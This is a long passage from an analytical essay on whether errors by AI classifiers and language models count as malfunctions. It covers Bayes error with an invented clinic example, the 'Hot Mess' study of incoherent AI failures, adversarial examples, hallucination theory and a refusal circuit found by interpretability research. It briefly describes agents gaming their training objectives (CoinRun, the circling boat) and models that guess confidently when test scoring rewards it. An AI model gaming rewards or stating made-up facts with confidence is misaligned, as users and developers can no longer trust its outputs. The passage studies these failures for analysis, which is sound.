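A hypothetical clinic sees 1,000 lesions, and its photographs show only whether each one's colour is even or uneven and whether it is small or large. There are 250 lesions in each of the four combinations. The table gives invented numbers of malignant lesions for each combination, and the errors that three rules would make. The best rule calls a lesion malignant only if it is both uneven and large. The colour rule calls every uneven lesion malignant, and the size rule calls every large lesion malignant.

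| Kind of lesion | Malignant, out of 250 | Errors by the best rule | Errors by the colour rule | Errors by the size rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, small | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uneven, small | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Even, large | 75 | 75 | 75 | 175 |
| Uneven, large | 200 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 380 | 230 | 280 | 330 |

The best rule gives each kind of lesion its more common diagnosis. No rule that sees only colour and size can make fewer than 230 errors, because the 5 malignant lesions among the small, even ones look exactly like the 245 benign ones. Statisticians call this minimum the irreducible error or Bayes error. If η(x) is the probability that a lesion with the appearance x is malignant, then

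Bayes error = the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over all lesions.

In the imaginary clinic it is (0.02 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 4, or 23%. It is irreducible only for a given kind of input. A biopsy can tell apart two lesions that look the same in a photograph, so a clinic that adds biopsies faces a lower minimum. (A comparable argument gives a lower bound on how often some language models make false statements.)

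Approximation error arises when a model cannot express the best rule. If the clinic's model can use colour or size but cannot combine them, the most it can achieve is the colour rule, which makes 50 more errors. Error from limited data arises because training sees only a sample. If size happens to look more informative than colour in a small sample, training will settle on the size rule, which adds another 50. Let R(f) be the share of lesions that a rule f gets wrong. Then

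R(trained rule) = Bayes error + [R(best rule the model can express) − Bayes error] + [R(trained rule) − R(best rule the model can express)]

33% = 23% + 5% + 5%.

Developers of real classifiers do not know η(x), so they cannot do this calculation and can only look for hints that an error is irreducible. The skin images that both Cino and colleagues' networks and the experienced dermatologists misclassified are good candidates, though both groups may have missed an informative detail.

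Every term in the sum can be present when nothing is damaged. Better photographs reduce the Bayes error, a more flexible model reduces the approximation error, and more examples reduce the error from limited data. Replacing the model with a fresh copy reduces none of these errors. The one complication is that a model from an unlucky training run can still count as a defective product of its training method.

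### Errors worth making

The total of 230 treats all errors alike, although missing a melanoma is far worse than alarming a healthy patient. Let p be the probability that a lesion is malignant. An alarm is a mistake only if the lesion is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. The expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. An alarm is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_false alarm, which rearranges to

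p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. On average, 20 of every 21 lesions with that probability are benign, so nearly all alarms close to the threshold are false. The imaginary clinic should now raise an alarm for every lesion except the small, even ones, which will produce 375 false alarms and 5 missed cancers. The number of errors rises from 230 to 380, but if a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 20, the weighted total falls from 3,650 to 475. Half of the clinic's 750 alarms are false even though nothing is wrong with its program.

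A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Vollmer and colleagues tried a cut-off of 0.31 on close-up photographs, which implies that a miss is about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes that the program's scores are accurate probabilities, which a network's scores often are not. On the same assumption, either cut-off would be too high for a clinic that considers a missed melanoma 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Using either one there would be a design error, since every copy with that setting would miss the same cancers.

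Natural selection seems to have given many of the body's alarms low thresholds for the same reason. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains why pain, cough, vomiting and anxiety are so often unnecessary. Suppose someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. This formula looks different from the one for the clinic because a person who runs uses the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion. Ignoring a real lion is therefore 9,900 calories worse than running from it, and the clinic's formula gives the same threshold, 100 / (100 + 9,900) = 1%.

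Nesse infers that 99% of such responses will be false alarms. This is strictly true only of noises right at the threshold, since a loud roar is much better evidence of a lion than a rustle is. Even so, a panic attack in the absence of danger can come from an alarm system that is working properly, like the cockroach's flight from a harmless puff of air. Better information would allow fewer false alarms with no loss of safety. Doctors can often suppress a cough or a fever without harm because the body responds so readily, but occasionally the response is necessary, and suppressing a cough too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

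False alarms can also result from a malfunction. A smoke detector with a dirty sensor goes off when there is no fire, and only its rate of false alarms could reveal the fault.

### Random, avoidable and unacceptable errors

An error can recur, be preventable, or be intolerable whether or not the system has malfunctioned. The same is true of errors that are isolated, unpreventable, or tolerable. It is therefore unsafe to infer a malfunction because an error keeps recurring, could have been prevented, or is intolerable, as people often do.

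| Kind of error | With a malfunction | In normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic | A copy with corrupted parameters calls every dark lesion benign | The referral classifier passes over the lesions that doctors pass over |
| Random | A failing memory chip alters a different number on each run | A language model, which picks its words partly by chance, gets a sum wrong one time in ten |
| Avoidable | Nobody compared the checksum of a damaged file | The developers chose a model that could not combine colour and size |
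| Unavoidable | A cosmic ray flips a bit despite every reasonable precaution | Two lesions look identical in photographs, but only one is malignant |
| Acceptable | A worn sensor spoils one photograph in a million | A smoke detector reacts to burnt toast |
| Unacceptable | A damaged copy clears patients who have cancer | A face recogniser in good order leads the police to detain the wrong person |

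Whether an error is avoidable depends on the available alternatives, and whether it is acceptable depends on the stakes. Both can change while the model stays the same, just as a car's exhaust becomes a misfunction once clean vehicles are cheap. Misfunction is therefore a poor guide to whether anything needs repair.

### Bias and variance in language models

The difference between systematic and random error has become part of the debate about advanced AI. One fear is that a very capable system will consistently pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. Another possibility is that it will fail by doing things that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common, using a standard formula from statistics:

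error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A second model answers 7, 10 and 13 equally often. Its answers average 10, so its average squared error of 6 is all from variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

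Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model many times, and they include irreducible noise as a third term in the formula. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed, assumed there was no noise, and asked it each question at least 30 times. In summer 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface step by step.

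The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half but more incoherent. Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, with a good deal of noise. In the imitation task, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. The researchers conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

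In the blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected to the paper's measure of incoherence. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that hardly ever errs can score as highly incoherent, while a model so broken that it gives the same answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent. The small models in the imitation task also had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. In the comments, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, accepted the point about the broken model but argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance is still less worrying, because its bad behaviour will not be consistent. The team also conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers, since the study measured only whether repeated attempts go wrong in the same way.

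*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation of the result about length. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the pattern would come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This explanation does not dispute the correlation, but it weakens the case for the forecast about industrial accidents.

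The errors of RobertM's broken model are pure bias, but bias is not evidence of a breakdown. The referral classifier is intact, and its errors are also pure bias, because it gives the same wrong answer about the same photograph every time. Variance is not evidence of a breakdown either. A failing chip produces it, and so does a sound language model, because developers make such models choose words partly at random. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. Averaging would also reduce the variance from a failing chip if the chip's effects were random.

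Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what a model does on average and what its training objective rewards. The second is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun shows the first gap, and the boat that circles in the lagoon shows the second. So developers can learn from bias that a model falls short of some standard, and even which one, while the model is exactly as training left it.

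### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, often too slightly for people to notice. In a famous case, an invisible change to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner (2020) also describes, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, stickers that make a network read a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made a face recogniser identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. Nobody has damaged these networks, although their errors look like breakdowns, and other networks with different training often make the same mistake about the same picture.

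Many researchers at first blamed chance patterns in the training data or the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. If chance patterns were the whole explanation, these errors would be an extreme case of error from limited data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a reason to think otherwise. They call a feature f of an image x useful if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an attacker could make. With E for the average over all images,

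useful: E[y × f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

Their hypothesis was that ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust, and that networks rely on them.

To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a target class for each picture, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and changed its label to match. A picture that still clearly looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

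A normally trained network got 95.3% of the test photographs right. The new network got 63.3% right when the researchers had chosen the target classes at random, and 43.7% when they had followed a fixed scheme in which, for example, the target for every dog was cat. Guessing would have got about 10% right. The fixed scheme is the harder test because everything a person can see in the pictures then points to the wrong class. On a larger collection of photographs, the corresponding figures were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%.

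The new network must have learned mainly from the invisible alterations, so these must resemble something that distinguishes real cats from real dogs. Ilyas and colleagues mention two qualifications. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the success with random targets could come from visible features that leaked in, and Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit features that distinguish the classes, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. But many adversarial errors seem to come from patterns that the training objective rewarded the network for using, and that objective did not restrict the network to what people can see.

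#### Artefacts and strange errors

A pattern can be useful without being a real feature of the thing pictured. Buckner proposes that some of these patterns are artefacts, which arise when a device processes its input in a particular way. For example, a viewer can use a lens flare to work out where the light is coming from, even though there was no bright disc in the scene. While working in Germany, Buckner used to cycle through a forest where flickering sunlight reliably brought on a visual migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He could have used the aura to tell that he was in that forest, although it wasn't a feature of the forest itself.

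The patterns might instead be real features that people do not see, just as some birds see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most humans. Buckner suggests checking whether very different learning methods pick up the same pattern, and whether intervening on it changes anything else. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on purpose. J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in a *Star Trek* film, so in that film they are not artefacts. An artefact also need not involve a malfunction. Buckner attributes the aura to a malfunction in the visual cortex, but a lens that produces flares may be an excellent lens.

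Rathkopf and Heinrichs, in *Trustworthy AI*, are more concerned with how such errors affect our confidence in a model. They call an error strange if it comes from a change in the input that people either do not notice or consider irrelevant, and also strikes people as wildly wrong. Such errors can occur without an attacker, as in ImageNet-A, which consists of ordinary images that researchers picked by hand because networks make radical errors on them. A program that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses can be wildly wrong in this sense, but a classifier that outputs only "benign" or "malignant" hardly can.

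Suppose an oncologist gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right, a program gets 990 right, and they disagree about a patient. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that the program's verdict must be better justified, because an error rate measures how often errors occur but not what kind they are. They borrow an example from Paul Humphreys, in which Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. This mistake seems to shake our confidence in all his judgements. Still, if the two records are all we know, the program is more likely to be right about this patient. The argument is more convincing about consequences, since a wildly wrong diagnosis may do more harm than a near miss. A decision threshold based on the harm of each wrong diagnosis can account for this, but only for mistakes that somebody has thought of.

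Sound networks make mistakes like Roger's, so we cannot infer from such mistakes that a network is malfunctioning. In a real person, they would be good reason to suspect a psychiatric disorder, because healthy people do not confuse cubes with hippopotamuses.

#### What later work has changed

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the fragile features are useful for anything besides learning from labels. They trained networks on these features in four ways, three of which use no labels, such as filling in hidden patches of an image. They compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on full images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust features reached 79.1% of the accuracy of those trained on full images, and networks trained on the fragile features reached 30.7%. Li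 and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This fits Buckner's suspicion, since a real feature of cats should be useful to more than one learning method.

Another explanation relies on superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap slightly. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with the one for "gibbon" by 0.1, and that an attacker activates each of them by 0.1. The gibbon feature then receives 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.01. In ordinary images, few of the overlapping features are active together, so the false signal stays small.

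Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them on attacked inputs reduced the superposition. They had only indirect evidence that robust training does the same in a real image classifier, and they note that researchers still do not agree on the basic mechanism. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. When a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones was trained on attacked inputs, it dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, even in settings where ordinary training dropped none. This is not very surprising, because Elimadi had made the weak features 30 times fainter than the strong ones.

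Some apparent errors have also turned out not to be errors. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that correctly classified 73.71% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. People also misclassified many of the pictures it got wrong, which suggests that the attacks had changed what those pictures showed and that the original labels were no longer a fair standard for them.

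These explanations imply different kinds of failure without malfunction. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network is like the classifier that relied on snow, because it uses a pattern that worked in training but that its developers would not have chosen. If superposition is the cause, the network is more like a healthy heart without oxygen, because the overlap does little harm on the kind of images the network was trained on, but the attacker supplies another kind. Both explanations could be true of the same network. Neither makes the error a malfunction, since every copy of the network is vulnerable to the same image. Whether it is a design error depends on what the developers had reason to expect, and developers of a system that reads road signs should expect some signs to have stickers on them.

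### Whether "expected" is an excuse

If even a sound model makes errors, a company can describe almost any harm as expected. TU Delft's *The political dimension of algorithmic error* makes the related complaint that when a face recogniser's mistake leads to someone's detention, people look for ways to fix the algorithm and rarely ask whether an algorithm should make such decisions at all.

A known error rate measures how often a model goes wrong in certain conditions, but the decision to build or use the model also depends on the alternatives and on who is harmed by the errors. The formula for the threshold has the same limitation, because it gives the policy that minimises expected harm under whatever weights someone enters but does not determine whose harm to count. Suppose that the police treat a missed suspect as 20 times as bad as an hour of an officer's wasted time. Under the formula,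 they should stop anyone with more than a 4.8% chance of being the suspect, and about 20 of every 21 people they stop near that threshold will be innocent. If they also count the harm to innocent people who are stopped, a false alarm might turn out to be as bad as a miss, and the threshold would rise to 50%, even though the recogniser would be no more or less sound than before.

The word "irreducible" can mislead in the same way. In the imaginary clinic, 23% is the minimum error rate only for someone who considers just colour and size. The errors may be inevitable given that choice, but the person could have chosen to consider other features too.

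An error also counts as expected only if somebody formed an expectation. Rathkopf and Heinrichs hold that people who analyse a model's errors carelessly, or ignore the analysis when they deploy the model, bear some of the blame for the ordinary errors that follow. Nobody can foresee a particular strange error, but anyone who knows that such errors occur can plan for them and warn patients. How much a known error rate should count in court is a separate question, but the rate applies only to the test conditions. A maker who has tested a skin classifier only on dermoscopic images therefore cannot call its errors on phone photographs expected.

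## Whether hallucination is a malfunction

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist who studies the causes of such errors. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

Calling plausible but false statements like these "hallucinations" makes them sound like symptoms of an illness. There is a good mathematical argument that ordinary training will lead an undamaged model to make them. But researchers who looked inside one model found a mechanism for declining to answer, and some false answers seem to occur when that mechanism misfires. The same wrong title could be both an expected result of training and the result of a misfire.

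### The dispute over the word

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this in pretraining by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it further, for example by having people rate its answers and training it to give the kind they rate highly.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that "hallucination" is a misleading word for what chatbots do. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of their argument, contrasts chatbots with Macbeth, whose eyesight is usually reliable but fails when he sees a dagger floating in the air. They argue that a chatbot has no comparable capacity, because it produces true and false sentences by the same process, which generates humanlike text without checking whether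 it is true.

Hicks and his colleagues prefer to call the output bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Hard bullshit involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit doesn't. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and suggest that it may also produce the hard kind because its function is to seem like a normal speaker. In their view, ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right, so a false sentence is no more a malfunction than a true one.

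In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" as names for chatbot mistakes. A person who hallucinates has a perceptual experience without a stimulus, but there is no evidence that chatbots have experiences, and their mistakes arise in producing language, not in perceiving. Some writers prefer "confabulation", which in psychology often means filling a gap in memory without intending to deceive, but a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Bullshit, even the soft kind, requires a speaker with an agenda, which Pantsar and Fabry say a chatbot lacks. They recommend plain words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong".

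*Language Without Propositions* (2026) uses the word "hallucination" only because it is customary, and argues that the term suggests a marginal bug when the cause lies in the basic design. It also distinguishes chatbots from human bullshitters, who understand the norm of truthfulness and could choose to follow it. A language model, it argues, has no concept of truth to disregard.

Much of this dispute is about whether chatbots have anything like a mind, but the answer would not settle whether they are malfunctioning. Even in people, hallucinations need not indicate a disorder. Pantsar and Fabry mention that healthy people often have them, for example after a bereavement.

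The claim about a shared process is more relevant. If a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, we don't need a breakdown to explain the false ones. But this doesn't show that truth is irrelevant to the model's function. A frog, for example, snaps at flies and at lead pellets by the same process, and that process may still have the function of catching food.

Pantsar and Fabry use "bug" for software that does not run as its programmers intended, and they think that neither bugs nor hardware defects typically cause a chatbot's factual mistakes. In their view, training has not taught the model every pattern that true answers depend on, and the result is a system designed to work most of the time. This is close to calling the mistakes errors in normal operation. But they also list factual accuracy among the aims of post-training, so in one sense a false answer is not what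 the programmers intended.

### Whether post-training gives a model the function of being right

The best reply to Hicks, Humphries and Slater is that post-training also aims at factual accuracy. They describe it as a stage in which people judge whether the output is sensible speech. Pantsar and Fabry say the output is judged on good language, correct facts and the avoidance of harm. Their account seems closer to the truth, since developers measure factual accuracy and advertise it.

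Post-training strengthens whatever mechanisms earn good ratings. On the historical account of function, if some of them earned good ratings by producing true answers, then producing true answers is their derived function. In that case, a chatbot that invents a dissertation title has failed at something it is supposed to do, although the failure may not be a malfunction.

Raters can reward only what they believe is true, so a mechanism that produces convincing answers may do as well as one that produces correct ones. A model's function also depends on how the scoring treats "I don't know". If a right answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, training favours being right as often as possible, and a model that guesses is doing what it should. If a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know", training favours answering only when the answer is likely to be right, and a wild guess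 is a failure even if it happens to be correct.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

A language model can be expected to make false statements even if its training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by relating writing to a simpler task, classification.

Take all the plausible texts that a model might produce, and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of erroneous ones. Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to tell which are which. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. We count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

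share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of test items misclassified − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces texts that it rates above the threshold and how often those texts appear in its training data. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave those texts too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities.

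The proof has two parts, one for errors above the threshold and one for valid texts below it, since these are the texts that get misclassified. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If δ is zero, the texts below the threshold have the same total probability under the model as in the training text. The model gives each valid text below the threshold a probability of at most 1/|E|, so these texts get at most |V|/|E| altogether, and the rest of that total goes to errors.

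For example, suppose that somebody asks for the birthday of a person whose birthday is missing from the training text. People reply to this question with the right date 80% of the time, and otherwise say that they don't know. There are 2 valid replies and 364 wrong dates. A model that imitates people well will say "I don't know" 20% of the time, but it has to spread the other 80% over 365 dates. Each date gets about 0.22%, which is below the threshold of 1/364, or 0.27%. The model therefore misclassifies the right date, which makes up 40% of the test. The formula gives

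2 × 40% − 2/364 − 0 = 79.5%,

and the model's actual rate of false replies is slightly higher, at 79.8%.

#### Facts that appear once

How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate the number with a method that goes back to Turing. Suppose that a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection. The chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is then about 12%. In the same way, the share of training examples that give a fact found nowhere else in the training text indicates how often questions will concern facts that the text never mentions. Call this share s. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

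share of false answers ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once among 100 million examples, and δ is zero, a pretrained model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. These need not be the birthdays that appeared once. Those serve only to estimate how many are missing.

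The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and can't be worked out from the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training text has no errors and that users ask about the same things the text covers, in the same proportions. Real text meets none of these conditions exactly. Kalai and colleagues expect most departures from them to make hallucination worse, and they cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirm the relationship.

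The theorem fits the familiar observation that models seldom get the capital of a country wrong, since every capital appears in the training text many times. It does not explain why models are notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, which also appear repeatedly, in publication lists and other people's references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. They similarly attribute mistakes in counting the letters of a word to the model receiving tokens instead of letters. In the terms used for classifiers, wrong birthdays are errors from limited data and miscounted letters are approximation errors, and a sound model can make both.

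### Why a model that can abstain need not hallucinate

A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never output a falsehood, which is consistent with the theorem. In the birthday example, this model would give that answer 100% of the time, while people give it 20% of the time, so δ is 80%. The formula then gives 80% − 0.5% − 80%, which is below zero and so rules out nothing.

The theorem therefore applies to models that closely imitate their training text, as pretrained models do. Adding many admissions of ignorance to the text does not solve the problem, since the people in the example already admit ignorance 20% of the time. They do so when they don't know the date, which is a poor guide to what is missing from the model's training. Post-training can make a model abstain more often than people do, which is why OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable.

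*Language Without Propositions* discusses a different argument that hallucination is inevitable, drawn from the theory of computation. For any language model, one can construct a list of correct outputs that the model fails to match on infinitely many inputs. But the list allows only one correct output for each input, so a model that abstains will usually fail to match it even though the model has said nothing false.

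#### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of how developers test models. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model that answers with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

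The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. If t is 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2 points.

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so even a guess at a birthday, with a one in 365 chance of being right, is worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In that test, another model marks each reply out of 10, and under the marking instructions it could give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors a 5 or 6.

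Developers use such scores to decide which models to keep. If the versions that guessed were kept because they scored better, then guessing is part of what their successors are supposed to do. A wrong guess is then a reasonable bet that lost, like the water flea's spikes. Developers may be selecting for guessing even if they want a model that admits ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust. In their comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of questions wrongly and declined to answer 63.2% on the usual version of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the question stated that there was no penalty for errors, the same model answered 76.7% wrongly and declined only 1.5%. Its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. The model had not changed, so the extra wrong answers resulted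 from the instruction and cannot be a sign of damage.

### How often models hallucinate

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also gave SimpleQA to four leading models. They report the share of right answers, and that share minus the share of wrong answers. The other figures are calculated from these two. The last two columns show the results when each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

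| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

These rates are for difficult questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, and they are weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers used each model's default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison.

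The check would probably have caught the wrong titles the chatbot gave for Kalai's dissertation, because it gave a different one each time. Most of the wrong answers that the check misses are ones that a model repeats. Every model also gave fewer right answers with the check, so adding it would lower a model's ranking on a test that counts only right answers.

A "hallucination rate" can be a share of all questions or a share of only the questions that a model did not get right. By the first measure, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 28% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 30%. By the second, Gemini's rate was about 97% and Claude's about 48%, because Claude often abstained and Gemini hardly ever did. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the second kind of measure. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right on the company's knowledge test in April 2026, the highest score until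 then, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate applies only to the other 43% of questions, so the model gave wrong answers to fewer than 39% of all the questions.

### A pathway for declining to answer

So far, false answers look like the normal product of prediction and guessing. The case for calling them a malfunction comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

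The researchers found that this model declines to answer by default. When it receives a question, features for "can't answer" become active and push it towards saying that it lacks the information. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. If the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, the known-entity features stay inactive and the model declines.

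To test this, Anthropic's researchers switched on the known-answer features during a question about Batkin, or suppressed the "can't answer" ones. They report that the model then quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess. Something similar can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The known-entity features may still suppress the default, and the model then makes up an answer.

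*Do I Know This Entity?* found a comparable mechanism in other models, using questions about films, cities, songs and sports players. The researchers identified patterns of activity that indicate whether a model recognises the thing it is asked about. By strengthening or weakening these patterns, they could make a model refuse to answer questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't know when it would otherwise have refused. They found the patterns in a version of the model without post-training, but the same patterns also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing detector.

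These results count against the claim that nothing in a chatbot bears on whether its text is true. The detector checks, roughly, whether the model has facts to draw on, though not whether a sentence is true. *Language Without Propositions* may still be right that models have no representation of truth itself, since recognising Michael Jordan is different from recognising that a sentence about him is true.

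The interventions show that the pathway can cause false answers, but not how many it causes in ordinary use. The activity researchers impose may also be stronger than any that occurs naturally. The Anthropic team's method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only part of the computation. A mechanism that responds to names also cannot explain why a model miscounts letters.

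### A misfire in an undamaged circuit

The two findings would fit together if the chatbot that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation had a pathway like Haiku's, though this is a guess. Kalai's name appears on many papers, so the known-entity features would respond to it and suppress the refusal. The dissertation's title is much rarer, so the model would have to produce something plausible instead.

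Pretraining explains why the model could not tell the right title from other plausible ones, and the pathway explains why it answered anyway. These explanations are compatible because they concern different stages of training. A sound model can be expected to make this error by the standard of pretraining, but by the standard of post-training the model failed to use the ability it acquired there to decline when it does not know.

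But a part can fail at its function without being broken. The detector has to rely on a cue, and familiarity is a reasonable one, because a model that has often encountered a name usually has some facts to go with it. When the detector responds to a familiar name for which the model lacks the relevant facts, it is like the frog snapping at a lead pellet. On Neander's reading, the detector's function is to respond to familiar names, and it has done that correctly. On Millikan's reading, its signal means something like "answerable", since later parts of the network use it to determine whether to answer, and here the signal is false. The detector is not broken on either reading. Even Fagerberg and Garson, who count every failure of function as a dysfunction, could accept this, because they would judge the detector by its most immediate effect, which did occur.

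The conditions also seem normal, since users often ask about people who are only slightly famous, and developers know this. The misfire is best described as a miss by a sound part in normal conditions. A detector that required more evidence would let through fewer false answers but block more true ones, as the consistency check does, so it may be sensible to accept some misses to keep the model useful.

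The false title could be called a malfunction under Baker's definition, which rests on intended function, if the developers intended the model to decline in this situation. OpenAI's published rules for its models support that reading, since they rank a wrong answer below no answer. But by the same reasoning, many of the misses that a good melanoma classifier makes at a sensible cut-off would also be malfunctions.

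The objection is stronger when it concerns a model's general behaviour. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models that a wrong answer would lose them 3 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Models that are supposed to decline when they are unsure should score above zero. But every copy of all four models has the fault, so it is a design error.

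A hallucination can still result from a malfunction. If corrupted parameters weakened the "can't answer" features in one copy of a model, that copy would produce made-up answers to questions for which the other copies output refusals.

The experimenters caused the clearest malfunction in this research by holding the known-answer features on. While held on, the features could not respond to whether a name was familiar, which they are supposed to be able to do. Claude's statement that Michael Batkin plays chess therefore came from a malfunctioning mechanism, but the invented dissertation titles probably did not.

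## Telling the two apart when debugging

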